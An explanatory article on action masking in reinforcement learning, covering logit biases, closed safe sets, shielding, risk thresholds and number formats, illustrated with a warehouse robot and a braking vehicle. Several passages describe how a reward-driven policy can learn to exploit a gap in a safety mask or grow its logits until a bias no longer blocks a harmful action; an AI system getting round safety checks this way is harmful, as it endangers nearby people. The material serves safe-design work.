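# Action masking with large negative logit biases: restricting a policy to a set of allowed actions

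## Background: how a policy chooses, and what a mask changes

Action masking restricts a decision-making program to some of the actions on its list. The program, usually a neural network, gives every action a score. Before the scores become probabilities, the mask lowers those of the disallowed actions so far that the program practically never picks them. The mask changes only the step from score to choice and leaves the network's weights as they were. Engineers use the method mainly in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards by trial and error. The same arithmetic can restrict the words a language model produces.

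### States, actions and returns

A delivery robot moves around a warehouse floor marked out as a grid. At each time step it takes one of four actions, moving one square north, east, south or west. The state is everything that affects what happens next: the robot's square, the parcel it carries and the positions of the people nearby. The robot receives a reward of 1 when it delivers a parcel and 0 at every other step.

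A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. Training looks for a policy with a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t=\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a delivery is worth 0.59 now if it is five steps away and 0.35 if it is ten steps away, so the robot does better by taking short routes.

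A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) points out that the usual formalism assumes the same actions are available in every state, so a robot standing against the south wall can still choose "south". Standard training algorithms for neural networks also lead designers to keep the same actions in every state, because they expect a fixed number of outputs. The designer then has to decide what happens when the robot picks "south" at the wall. The environment can do nothing, give a penalty or report an error, or a mask can prevent the robot from making that choice.

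### From scores to probabilities

The unnormalised score that the network gives an action is its logit, here $l_i$ for action $a_i$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(a_i\mid s)=\frac{\exp(l_i)}{\sum_j \exp(l_j)}$$

Only the differences between logits matter. An action whose logit is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as probable, whatever the absolute values.

An action mask is a list, computed for the current state, that marks each action as allowed ($m=1$) or disallowed ($m=0$). Put into the softmax, it gives the masked policy:

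$$\pi_m(a_i\mid s)=\frac{m(s,a_i)\,\exp(l_i)}{\sum_j m(s,a_j)\,\exp(l_j)}$$

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) uses this form. Programmers more often get the same result with a replacement mask, which overwrites the logit of each disallowed action with a large negative number $M$ or with minus infinity. The exponential of either is zero for practical purposes. An additive bias instead adds the large negative number to the logit, so the masked logit still depends on the network's own score.

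*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives a simple example with four actions, each with a logit of 1.0 and therefore a probability of 0.25. The third action is invalid. Replacing its logit with $M=-10^8$ reduces its probability to virtually zero and raises the other three to 0.33 each. In the same way, masking "south" for the robot at the south wall leaves it an even choice among the remaining actions.

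Equal logits hide one property of the formula. Suppose the logits are 2 for east, 1 for north, 1 for south and 0 for west. East then has probability 0.53, north and south 0.20 each, and west 0.07. Mask east, and north and south go to 0.42 each and west to 0.16. Each remaining action has grown by the same factor, and the ratios between them are what they were. So the probability taken from the disallowed action does not flow to the best substitute. It spreads according to scores that the network already had, and if training never gave the network much reason to tell north from west, the masked choice between them will be a poor one. (If the mask disallows all four actions, the denominator is zero and the formula gives no answer. The system then needs a fallback action, something fixed in advance to do when nothing is allowed.)

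### Four terms from training

Most research on masking trains the policy by policy gradient. The method runs the current policy, records the returns, and shifts the network's weights $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected return $J$:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,G_t\Big]$$

Training makes actions more probable when high returns follow them. The update formula includes the probability of the chosen action, so a mask can change what the policy learns as well as which actions it chooses.

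Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is a policy-gradient method that Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. It updates the policy several times on the same batch of experience but limits the size of each update. With a common setting, the objective gives no further credit once an action's probability has moved about 20 per cent in the favoured direction.

A Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. Some algorithms learn Q-values and take the action with the highest one. With a mask, such an algorithm takes the highest value among the allowed actions only, and it applies the same restriction when it estimates the value of the next state (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*).

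The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and it depends on their order. In the four-action example, the divergence of the masked policy from the unmasked one is $\log(4/3)$, about 0.29. The divergence of the unmasked policy from the masked one is infinite if the masked action's probability is exactly zero, because the unmasked policy still gives that action some probability.

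### Origins in game-playing systems

Masking spread through games in which only a small fraction of all actions is available at any moment. *StarCraft II* (2017), which introduced that strategy game as a reinforcement learning environment, defined about 300 kinds of command. Many depend on context; a player must select a unit before ordering it to move, for example. The interface therefore listed the available commands at every step and treated any other as an error. The baseline agents masked out the unavailable kinds of command and renormalised the probabilities of the rest, which the paper describes in three sentences. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), on DeepMind's AlphaZero, describes masking in one sentence. AlphaZero's chess policy covered 4,672 possible moves, and the program set the probability of illegal ones to zero.

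The most often cited number on this subject is 1,837,080, which Huang and Ontañón give as the size of the action space in Dota 2, a team battle game. It comes from *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI's account of the system that beat the professional team OG. The number is an upper bound, calculated by multiplying 30 main commands by 4 delays, 189 target units and 81 positions on a small grid. It includes actions that the system filtered out with simple scripts, which checked, for instance, whether a valid target was nearby or whether an ability was still recharging. In the two games against OG, an average of 8.1 main commands were available at a time, and the average number of available actions ranged from 8,000 to 80,000 depending on the hero, which is between 0.4 and 4 per cent of the full list.

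The difficulty is easier to see in μRTS, a much smaller and simpler strategy game that Huang and Ontañón used. The agent must first pick the map square of a unit it wants to command, and usually only two squares hold such a unit. A random pick succeeds 2 times in 16 on a 4 by 4 map, and 2 times in 576 on a 24 by 24 map. An agent that has to discover which squares work by trial and error spends most of its early experience on orders that do nothing.

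Huang and Ontañón found no detailed account of how to implement masking. Earlier work had treated it as an auxiliary detail, usually in a few sentences, with no theory of why it was compatible with policy gradients. A year later, in *Gym-μRTS*, Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) named masking as one of two additions to PPO that were essential for playing the full game. In 2026, Zabounidis and colleagues described it as standard practice across strategy games, combinatorial optimisation and robotics. *Two-Bridge* (2026), a StarCraft II benchmark, uses masking to make "attack" available only when enemies are present.

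### Impossible actions and harmful ones

Suppose the warehouse robot has a wall to its south and a walkway full of people to its east. The same line of code can mask both directions, even though only south is impossible. The robot could go east, and that route is shorter, but it may hurt someone.

The literature often uses one word for both inapplicable and unsafe actions. Zabounidis and colleagues define a "valid" action as one that is applicable and safe. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) describes masks that exclude "irrelevant, unavailable or unsafe" actions. Krasowski and colleagues list Huang and Ontañón's work in their survey table of provably safe methods, although the invalid actions there are breaches of game rules. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) states that,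 to its authors' knowledge, masking had so far been used only to exclude invalid actions. The Krasowski survey contradicts this, since it lists 2018 work by Fulton and Platzer that masked unsafe choices in adaptive cruise control. Because the terminology is inconsistent, a reader who wants to know whether a result concerns safety has to check what the mask excluded.

The distinction matters because most of the evidence for masking comes from masking impossible actions. Masking the wall doesn't change the robot's return, since no route went through it, but masking the walkway removes a route the robot could have used. If delivering the parcel takes five steps by the walkway and ten by the detour, the mask lowers the return from 0.59 to 0.35, and east has the highest value under a reward that counts only parcels. In *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Kanervisto, Scheller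 and Hautamäki describe a milder version of this tradeoff in video games, where removing actions makes exploration easier but may restrict what the agent can do.

Zabounidis and colleagues prove that training without a mask can suppress useful actions, but their proof assumes that, in every state the agent visits, each invalid action is strictly worse than the best valid one. This is plainly true of opening a door where there is no door. It is not true at the walkway, unless the designer has already included the harm in the reward. The reward also encourages the robot to move towards the walkway, whereas it gives no incentive to move towards a wall. If the mask has a gap at one square along the walkway's edge, further training is therefore likely to make the robot use that gap regularly.

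A mask taken from the environment's own rules is a true mask, and it can be exactly right. AlphaZero had perfect knowledge of the rules of chess, and StarCraft II supplies a list of available commands. No rulebook lists the safe moves in a warehouse, however. According to Krasowski and colleagues, a hard guarantee of safety requires a model that covers all the safety-relevant behaviour of the robot and its surroundings, and a check that every state the action could lead to is safe and offers a further safe action. For the walkway, this means bounding where each person might step next. Only some of the safe actions generally pass such a check, so the allowed set (the actions that the mask leaves open) generally omits some safe actions even when everything works as intended.

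Some mistakes also do more harm than others. In Dota 2, an order with an invalid target does nothing. Huang and Ontañón left their mask incomplete for simplicity. It covered the choice of unit and of attack target, but the agent could still pick invalid parameters for an order. This was good enough for their purpose, because a wasted step does little harm and they were measuring how fast the agents learned to harvest resources. A walkway mask with an omission of that size would be a hazard, and you could not detect it from a learning curve.

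A logit of $-10^8$ removes an action whatever the reason for masking it. Showing that the list of allowed actions is the right one requires separate evidence that measures harm. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving system whose safety layer masks dangerous lane changes for a PPO agent and falls back on adaptive cruise control when no safe action remains. The system avoided all collisions on highD, a dataset of recorded motorway traffic. Collisions are the right thing to measure, but the recorded drivers do not react to the agent's car.

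## Working out which actions to allow

An action mask needs a yes or a no for every action in the current state. Krasowski and colleagues write the check that supplies the answer as a function of the state and the action together:

$$\varphi(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the check has verified that } a \text{ is safe in } s\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The actions allowed in state $s$ are those for which the check $\varphi(s,a)$ returns 1. A 0 may mean that the action is dangerous, or only that the check could not determine whether it is. A check that guarantees safety must never return 1 for a dangerous action.

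A lookup is enough to tell whether an action would move the agent into a wall. But a dangerous action may not cause harm until several steps later, so the designer has to decide how many steps ahead to check.

### One step ahead is not enough

A vehicle drives along a line towards a wall. Its position $x$ is a whole number and its speed $v$ is 0, 1 or 2. At each step the controller changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1, within those limits, and the vehicle then moves forward by its new speed. The vehicle crashes if its position reaches 5 or more.

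The obvious mask, which disallows any action that causes a crash at the next step, can let the vehicle reach a state where every action causes a crash. Suppose the vehicle is at $x=2$ with speed 2, its top speed, so it can only brake or keep its speed. Braking takes it to $x=3$ at speed 1, and keeping speed takes it to $x=4$ at speed 2. The mask allows both because neither is a crash. But from $x=4$ at speed 2, braking takes the vehicle to $x=5$ and keeping speed takes it to $x=6$, and both are crashes. The crash became unavoidable one step earlier, when the mask let the vehicle keep its speed.

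Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, make the same point with a car that must slow down long before it reaches a cliff. Looking two steps ahead would be enough for this car, but a faster one would need more steps, and the designer would have to know how many. It is better to work out once which states still allow the car to avoid the cliff.

### Deleting the states with no way out

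The aim is a closed safe set, meaning a set of safe states in each of which some action is certain to keep the system inside the set. For a finite list of states, a short algorithm finds the largest one:

1. Start with every state that does not itself break the safety rule.
2. Delete each state that has no action certain to lead to a state still on the list.
3. Repeat step 2 until a full pass deletes nothing.
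4. In each remaining state, allow exactly those actions whose possible next states are all on the list.

In symbols, with $\mathrm{Next}(s,a)$ for the set of states that can follow action $a$ in state $s$:

$$R_{k+1}=\{\,s\in R_k : \mathrm{Next}(s,a)\subseteq R_k \text{ for some } a\,\}$$

The vehicle has 15 states that are not crashes, five positions with three speeds each. The first pass deletes $x=4$ at speed 2, since both of its actions crash. Two actions led there, keeping speed at $x=2$, $v=2$ and accelerating at $x=2$, $v=1$. Both of those states have another action to fall back on, so the second pass deletes nothing and the algorithm stops with 14 states. The finished mask differs from the one-step mask in just two places:

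| State | Actions that do not crash at once | Actions allowed after the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| $x=2$, $v=1$ | −1, 0, +1 | −1, 0 |
| $x=2$, $v=2$ | −1, 0 | −1 |
| $x=3$, $v=2$ | −1 | −1 |
| $x=4$, $v=1$ | −1 | −1 |
| $x=4$, $v=2$ | none | state deleted |

In this example the first pass deletes every state that has to go, so it doesn't show why the pass is repeated. A top speed of 3 makes a second pass necessary. The first pass then deletes $x=4$ at speeds 2 and 3, and $x=3$ at speed 3. It keeps $x=2$ at speed 3, because braking there leads to $x=4$ at speed 2, which is not a crash. The second pass deletes $x=2$ at speed 3, because $x=4$ at speed 2 is no longer on the list. A third pass changes nothing.

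The guarantee follows by induction. Suppose the vehicle starts in a remaining state and takes only allowed actions. If it is in a remaining state at step $t$, it has at least one allowed action, because the algorithm deletes states that have none. Every state that can follow an allowed action is also a remaining state, so the vehicle is in a remaining state at step $t+1$ and, by the same reasoning, at every later step. Since no remaining state is a crash, the vehicle never crashes. Krasowski and colleagues prove their general result this way.

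The argument doesn't depend on the policy, so it holds for an untrained network that picks actions at random and for one whose reward favours hitting the wall. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) states as a proposition that every strategy that respects the allowed sets stays safe during and after learning. The proof assumes that the system starts inside the set, that the list of possible next states is complete, and that the controller knows which state it is in.

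In step 2, "certain" means certain no matter what other people and machines do. Researchers in formal methods treat the problem as a game against the environment, in which a state is safe if the controller has a strategy that works against every move the environment can make. They call the remaining states the winning region, and the mask from step 4 the maximally permissive strategy, because it allows every action that some safe strategy would use. According to *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023), building and solving the game takes time proportional to the number of states, but that number can be very large. A warehouse floor of 10 by 10 squares gives the robot 100 positions. Each person on the floor multiplies the number of states by 100, so five people bring it to a trillion.

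### Where masks come from

The simplest source of a mask is a rule written by hand. In *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, a mask for a simulated car allows only steering values within two positions of the current one. With 11 steering values and two throttle settings, the network scores 22 actions, and the mask leaves 10 of them, or fewer near the ends of the steering range. The check compares two integers and needs no model of the road. It doesn't consider whether there is a car in front, because it is meant to speed up learning and make steering smoother.

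Hand-written rules can ensure safety when engineers built the whole system and can list its states. The same paper describes a traffic-signal controller by Müller and colleagues, which chooses only among phases that do not conflict and masks any phase change that is not in a graph of legal transitions. It also describes a small robot by Tsampazis and colleagues, whose mask blocks moves towards obstacles its sensors have detected. This one-step check protects the robot only if it can stop within the range of its sensors.

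Model checking automates the looking ahead. A model checker is a program that takes a model of the system and a rule, and computes whether the system can break the rule, or how likely it is to. Engineers write the rule in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. The vehicle's rule is "always $x<5$". Other rules involve durations, such as Alshiekh and colleagues' example of a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. The valve's position at a single moment cannot show whether this rule has been broken, so the software turns the rule into a small automaton that tracks the time since the valve opened. It then adds the automaton's state to the system's state, and the deletion algorithm can run as before.

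Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present a Python library, TempestPy, that turns such a calculation into an action mask. The user supplies a model in PRISM (a text language for probabilistic systems), a safety property, a risk threshold $\delta$, and a function that translates each observation into a state of the model. The library then computes a risk for every state and action:

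$$\mathrm{risk}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\;p_{\min}(s',h-1)$$

Here $p_{\min}(s',h-1)$ is the lowest probability, over all policies, of a breach within the remaining $h-1$ steps from $s'$. The mask allows the actions whose risk is at most $\delta$. The paper's sample code uses a horizon of 15 steps and a $\delta$ of 0.05. TempestPy does the calculation once, before training, and at each step only looks up the stored values and passes on the mask. A user who distrusts the probabilities assigned to other agents can treat those agents as adversarial instead, and the calculation then gives the worst-case risk.

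With the library in place, most of the remaining effort goes into building the model. Pranger and Könighofer note that many reinforcement learning practitioners do not know PRISM, and that a realistic model has to leave out whatever is irrelevant to safety to stay small enough. Somebody has to judge what can be left out. Pranger and Könighofer generate their models automatically, but only for their own family of grid worlds, which are much simpler than a factory.

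A theorem prover works with formulas instead of lists of states, so one proof can cover infinitely many states. The vehicle shows the idea. Braking at every step from speed $v$ carries it forward another $(v-1)+(v-2)+\dots+1=v(v-1)/2$ squares, so a state has a way out exactly when

$$x+\frac{v(v-1)}{2}\le 4$$

One braking step leaves the left-hand side unchanged:

$$(x+v-1)+\frac{(v-1)(v-2)}{2}=x+\frac{v(v-1)}{2}$$

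A moving vehicle that satisfies the inequality can therefore always keep satisfying it by braking, and a standing vehicle can stay where it is. The mask reduces to a single test on the next state for any top speed, and if the wall is somewhere else, only the 4 changes. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues report in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that Fulton and co-workers used a theorem prover in a similar way on systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. Somebody has to find the right inequality and choose the variables by hand, which Könighofer and colleagues call a major drawback. Later work trained a detector to locate the safety-critical objects in images.

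Reachable-set computation suits continuous motion among other road users. The check computes an outer bound on every state that could result from a candidate action followed by a fixed plan, typically braking. It allows the action if the bound never touches an unsafe state and ends in a safe terminal set, such as standing still on the hard shoulder. The lane-change system tested on highD predicted the worst-case space that surrounding vehicles could occupy and masked any lane change that entered it. The calculation usually runs again at every decision. Bounds wide enough for a hard guarantee also rule out many actions. If the model assumes that each pedestrian could sprint in any direction, a robot can't enter most of the warehouse. Krasowski and colleagues report that practitioners often weaken the specification instead, by not counting unavoidable violations that others cause, such as a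 person walking into a stationary robot.

Whether a check requires the vehicle to reach a safe terminal set determines which mistakes a short horizon produces. At $x=0$ and speed 2, the vehicle can safely keep its speed for one step, but it then needs two braking steps to stop. A reachable-set check with a two-step horizon doesn't reach the standstill, so it rejects this safe action. A model checker with a short horizon and no terminal set can instead underestimate risk. With a one-step horizon, it assigns zero risk to keeping speed at $x=2$ and speed 2.

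### When no action is allowed

Inside a closed safe set, at least one action is always allowed. If none is, the system started outside the set, the check ran out of time, the environment behaved in a way the model didn't include, or the mask was never closed. A mask based on a risk threshold can also leave no allowed actions during normal operation. Pranger and Könighofer call a state "dangerous" when the risk of every action in it exceeds the threshold.

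The code has to check for states with no allowed actions before the softmax, because masking doesn't work there. Replacing every logit with $-10^8$ makes them all equal, so the policy chooses evenly among disallowed actions. Adding the same negative bias to every logit gives the unmasked policy. Using minus infinity leads to zero divided by zero, and the program crashes or passes on "not a number".

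As a fallback, TempestPy allows the actions with the lowest risk. This keeps the system running, but the probability of harm doesn't reflect how severe the harm is. At $x=4$ and speed 2, both actions have a risk of 1, so the rule ranks hitting the wall at speed 1 and at speed 2 equally. Designers who use this fallback should break ties by severity.

A separate failsafe controller, such as the lane-change system's adaptive cruise control, is the other common choice. A slow robot can simply stop and wait. Such a controller is only as good as the state in which it takes over, and braking is no help at $x=4$, $v=2$. The reachable-set check deals with this in advance. It passes an action only after confirming that a braking plan from there ends safely, so if the next check fails, the system still has the plan from the last successful one. (This works only if the braking plan fits the worst case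 that the model describes.)

The allowed set can also be empty when the controller cannot tell which state it is in. Suppose the vehicle is at $x=4$ and the sensor cannot distinguish speed 0 from speed 1. At speed 0 the only allowed action is to keep the speed, and at speed 1 it is to brake, so no single action is safe in both states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) therefore works with sets of states that fit the observations so far, and allows an action only if every set that might follow still has a safe way to continue. According to the paper, a rule that only forbids bad states can also end up blocking every action. Its masks include a goal the agent must be able to reach, which keeps it out of dead ends. In the vehicle example, a simpler fix is to define braking at a standstill as an action that does nothing.

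### Risk thresholds

The induction argument needs every step to be certain. Suppose instead that the mask contains mistakes, and that at each step the policy has a 0.1 per cent chance of taking a wrongly allowed action. The chance that this happens at least once in 1,000 independent steps is

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 0.63$$

The chance per step would have to be about 1 in 100,000 to bring the total down to 1 per cent. This chance may also rise during training if the wrongly allowed action earns reward, as it does at a gap along the walkway.

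Designers accept such odds because requiring certainty can rule out every useful action. If the vehicle's brake fails once in a hundred tries, leaving its speed unchanged, no moving state is certain to avoid the wall, because the brake might fail every time. The algorithm therefore deletes all ten moving states, and the mask keeps the vehicle parked permanently. At $x=4$ and speed 1, braking has a risk of 1 per cent. At $x=3$ and speed 2, the brake has to work twice in a row, so the risk is about 2 per cent. A risk threshold of 5 per cent lets the vehicle move again and restores exactly the actions that the mask allowed when the brake was perfect.

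That threshold does not limit the risk of the whole journey or of a working day. The formula gives the risk of one action, assuming that the system behaves as safely as possible from then on. Könighofer and colleagues say that their version rests on this assumption. A vehicle that gets to $x=3$ at speed 2 a hundred times a day stays under the 5 per cent threshold each time, but its chance of at least one crash that day is 87 per cent.

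Könighofer and colleagues compute risks while the system runs, which they call online shielding. The method suits a robot that makes decisions only at junctions. While the robot crosses a corridor, the program builds a model of the next few steps from the junction ahead, including the possible movements of other agents, and computes the risk of each option there. The program then applies one of two thresholds. A relative threshold $\delta$ allows an action if

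$$\delta\cdot\mathrm{risk}(a)\le\min_{a'}\mathrm{risk}(a')$$

and an absolute threshold $\lambda$ allows it if its risk is at most $\lambda$. The relative form goes back to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), where $\delta=1$ keeps only the safest actions and $\delta=0$ blocks nothing.

If three corridors have risks of 2, 3 and 10 per cent, a relative threshold of $\delta=0.5$ allows any corridor with up to twice the lowest risk, which means the first two. An absolute threshold of $\lambda=0.05$ allows the same two. If the risks are instead 40, 45 and 90 per cent, the relative threshold still allows the first two corridors, but the absolute threshold allows none, and the program falls back on the corridor with the 40 per cent risk. The relative threshold always allows at least the safest action, but it is most lenient when every option is bad. It is also oddly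 strict when risks are low. If one corridor has no risk, any $\delta$ above zero blocks a corridor with a risk of one in a million.

The tests used a two-player version of the game Snake. Every computation took less than a second when looking up to 17 steps ahead. The time grew exponentially with this horizon, averaging over ten seconds at close to 30 steps. An earlier shield for a similar problem, computed in advance with a horizon of only 10, took about six hours. With a horizon of 15, a simple learning agent had no losses through collision during training. In one comparison, agents trained with a stricter threshold of $\lambda=0.01$ earned slightly less than those with $\lambda=0.5$, because the mask kept them away from apples whenever there was a small risk nearby and the opponent finished first.

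Könighofer and colleagues give no upper limit on the computation time, so they recommend the method only where the agent can wait for the answer. A car on a motorway cannot wait, because it has to make decisions almost constantly.

### Masks that read the state from an image

Sometimes the rule is easy to write down but hard to apply, because it refers to facts that the agent has to infer from pixels. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem using puzzles, including Sudoku boards made of images of handwritten digits. An agent may write a 1 in a cell only if there is no 1 in the same row or column. To apply the rule, it has to read the board without labels for the digits.

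One system first compiles the logical constraints of a puzzle, such as that no cell holds two numbers, into a diagram that gives every inconsistent description of the board a probability of zero. A neural network takes an image of the board as input and sets the probabilities of the consistent descriptions. The system picks the most probable description, checks each action's precondition against it, and masks the actions that fail. The only feedback after each move is whether it broke a constraint, and the system uses this to train the network. For a 5 by 5 board of images, the diagram covers 125 basic facts and 782 clauses. The diagram can grow exponentially with the number of facts and constraints, but the system compiles it only once, and later queries take time proportional to its size.

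Over 16 tasks, between 0.1 and 6.1 per cent of training episodes contained a violation. On the 5 by 5 image boards the rate was 2.5 per cent, compared with 53.7 per cent for a rival method with softer masks and 100 per cent for PPO without a mask. Most violations came early, when the network could not yet interpret the board images. This is a large improvement for an agent that learns puzzles, but it would be no use for a robot among people, which must avoid those early mistakes.

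Two features of the design would need to change before such a mask could guard against harm. First, the system uses only the most probable description. If the network gives 55 per cent to "the walkway is empty" and 45 per cent to "there is a child on it", the mask allows actions that require an empty walkway. A safety mask would have to test each action against every description that is still reasonably likely. Second, the mask checks preconditions only one step ahead. In the four-queens puzzle, where four queens must stand on a 4 by 4 board without attacking each other, no solution has a queen in a corner. Placing the first queen there breaks no rule, so the mask allows the move, and the policy has to learn from reward to avoid it.

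### Learning an unknown mask by trying

In the puzzles, the preconditions were known in advance. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (October 2026) studies how much harder a problem becomes when the agent must learn the mask and can only find out whether an action is valid by attempting it. One motivating example is civil engineering, where each action refines a building's design and only a long simulation can show whether the result meets the constraints, so nobody can check every possible design beforehand.

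The setting is idealised. Each state-action pair has $d$ known numerical features $\phi(s,a)$, and the pair is valid if a weighted sum of them, $\phi(s,a)^\top u^\star$, is positive. The learner does not know the weights $u^\star$, but it sees the exact value of the sum when it attempts an action. An invalid action sends it to a "cemetery" state, where it earns nothing for the rest of the episode. The learner plays $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each. Its regret $R(T)$ is the expected reward it loses compared with a policy that knew the mask from the start.

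As the scores come in, the learner keeps every set of weights that fits them. Some actions are then valid under all the remaining weights and some are invalid under all of them. The rest are unsettled, and a sensible learner never again tries an action that it could have known to be invalid. Even so, for any algorithm there is a mask on which

$$\mathbb{E}[R(T)]\ge\frac{H}{4}\min\{T,\,d-1\}$$

The proof uses a room with $d-1$ doors, only one of them valid. Behind the valid door the learner earns 1 at every step, while opening a wrong door forfeits the reward for the whole episode. Every wrong door shows the same score, so opening one rules out that door but gives no information about the others. No algorithm can therefore do better than trying new doors until it finds the valid one. With 16 doors and ten steps per episode, the formula gives a loss of at least 40 once the learner has had 16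 episodes. A learner that tries each door once until it finds the right one opens 7.5 wrong doors on average and loses 75.

The paper also shows that an algorithm that always plans as if the most favourable remaining mask were true loses at most $H\cdot\min\{T,d\}$, because each invalid attempt determines one more direction of the unknown weights. A problem with a million state-action pairs and 20 features therefore leads to at most 20 invalid attempts. This is a strong result for building designs, but it depends on receiving exact scores. A collision gives only a yes or no, not a score, so the limit of $d$ attempts does not apply, and 20 collisions would be too many in any case.

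The reward lost by testing an action also depends on where the learner tests it. In a second example, some of the doors lead to a chain of rooms that yields nearly as much reward as the best route, and in the last room the learner can test the same unknown weights while risking only one step of reward. The optimistic algorithm never goes there, because any untried door might be worth more than the chain. The paper's alternative, a planning algorithm, gives the learner a bonus for reaching an unsettled action and keeps the bonus just large enough for exploring to look worthwhile. The learner therefore prefers experiments that risk little reward, at the end of a route it knows to be valid. In tests on 1,000 small random problems, starting from an old mask known to be close to the new one reduced the regret of both algorithms. The planning algorithm did better at every number of features except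 the smallest, though its advantage shrank when the masks were further apart.

When a wrong attempt can injure someone, the learner has to find out which actions are safe without trying them, using a source such as a simulator, an earlier mask or a model of the physics. Krasowski and colleagues describe methods that start from a small set of states the user believes to be safe and extend it with experience, although these methods still occasionally allow an unsafe action. In the room with 16 doors, a learner that refused every door it had not verified would avoid mistakes but never get out.

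## Applying the bias: how large it must be and where it goes

Once the program has the list of allowed actions, it must push the other logits down far enough. With $M$ for the fixed value of a replacement mask and $B$ for the size of an additive bias, the logit $l_i$ of a disallowed action becomes

$$l_i'=M\quad\text{(replacement mask)}\qquad\qquad l_i'=l_i-B\quad\text{(additive bias)}$$

Both methods leave the logits of allowed actions unchanged. They give practically the same probabilities with numbers as large as $10^8$, but with smaller numbers both can fail, for different reasons.

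### How large an additive bias has to be

Write $D$ for the disallowed actions and $A$ for the allowed ones. After an additive bias, the total probability of the disallowed actions is

$$P(D)=\frac{\sum_{i\in D}e^{l_i-B}}{\sum_{i\in D}e^{l_i-B}+\sum_{j\in A}e^{l_j}}$$

Dropping terms from the denominator can only make the fraction larger, so keep just the term of the highest allowed logit. Each of the $k$ terms in the numerator is at most as large as the term of the highest disallowed logit. Together these steps give

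$$P(D)\le k\,e^{d-B},\qquad d=\max_{i\in D}l_i-\max_{j\in A}l_j$$

Here $d$ is the highest logit among the disallowed actions minus the highest among the allowed ones. Suppose $k=40$ and $d=10$, so that without a mask the most probable disallowed action would be about 22,000 times as probable as the most probable allowed one. A bias of $B=20$ may then be too small, because the bound on the probability of choosing a disallowed action is $40e^{-10}\approx 0.0018$. A robot that made 1,000 such choices a day could have an 84 per cent chance of taking at least one disallowed action each day. With $B=100$ the bound is about $3\times10^{-38}$, which is negligible.

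The formula also gives the bias needed for a target probability $p$:

$$B\ge d+\ln(k/p)$$

To keep the chance of picking a disallowed action to one in a billion per choice in this example, $B$ has to be about 35. The required bias depends much more on $d$ than on the number of disallowed actions, since doubling that number adds only 0.7.

The network determines the gap $d$, and training can change it. Suppose the walkway is the only disallowed action, the detour is the only allowed one, and $B=20$. The walkway's probability is about 0.00005 at $d=10$, about 0.007 at $d=15$, and 0.5 at $d=20$. If the reward counts only parcels, every early delivery by the walkway raises the walkway's logit and makes the policy more likely to choose it again. The gap can also grow when the policy never chooses the walkway, because the same weights produce the logits in every state. A bias that was large enough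 at the start of training may therefore be too small by the end.

One remedy is to limit the logits. If the last layer can only output scores between −10 and 10, then $d$ is at most 20 whatever the weights are, and a bias of 45 keeps the total probability of 40 disallowed actions below one in a billion.

A replacement mask avoids this problem because it discards the network's logit for each disallowed action and uses $M$ instead. Its weakness is that $M$ is a fixed value, while the network's logits can drift away from zero because the softmax depends only on the differences between them. If $M=-20$ and the best allowed logit drifts to −30, each disallowed action becomes about 22,000 times as probable as the best allowed one. The drift would not affect an additive bias. For a prohibition, the sensible choice is replacement with an $M$ far below any logit the network could produce. A moderate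 additive bias suits a preference that the network should be able to override.

### Number formats

Computers store logits in number formats with a limited range, usually float32. Large networks often use a 16-bit format to save memory and time. This is either float16, which has a small range, or bfloat16, which has nearly the range of float32 but only two or three significant digits. In each format, a small enough exponential underflows, meaning it rounds to exactly zero.

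| Format | Largest number | Gap below the top logit at which a probability becomes exactly zero | Stored value of $-10^8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | $3.4\times10^{38}$ | about 104 | −100,000,000 |
| bfloat16 | $3.4\times10^{38}$ | about 93 | −100,139,008 |
| float16 | 65,504 | about 17 | out of range |

The third column applies when the program computes the softmax in the same format. In float32, a disallowed logit 104 below the best allowed one works as well as one at minus infinity, so most of the $10^8$ is only a margin against drift.

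The familiar constant is outside float16's range, so converting it produces either minus infinity or an error that stops the program, depending on the operation. A finite alternative is −10,000. Another popular constant, the lowest float32 number (about $-3.4\times10^{38}$), overflows in bfloat16, whose lowest finite number is slightly closer to zero. It is safer to look up the lowest finite number in the logits' format. PyTorch, the library used by most of the code discussed here, has a function for this.

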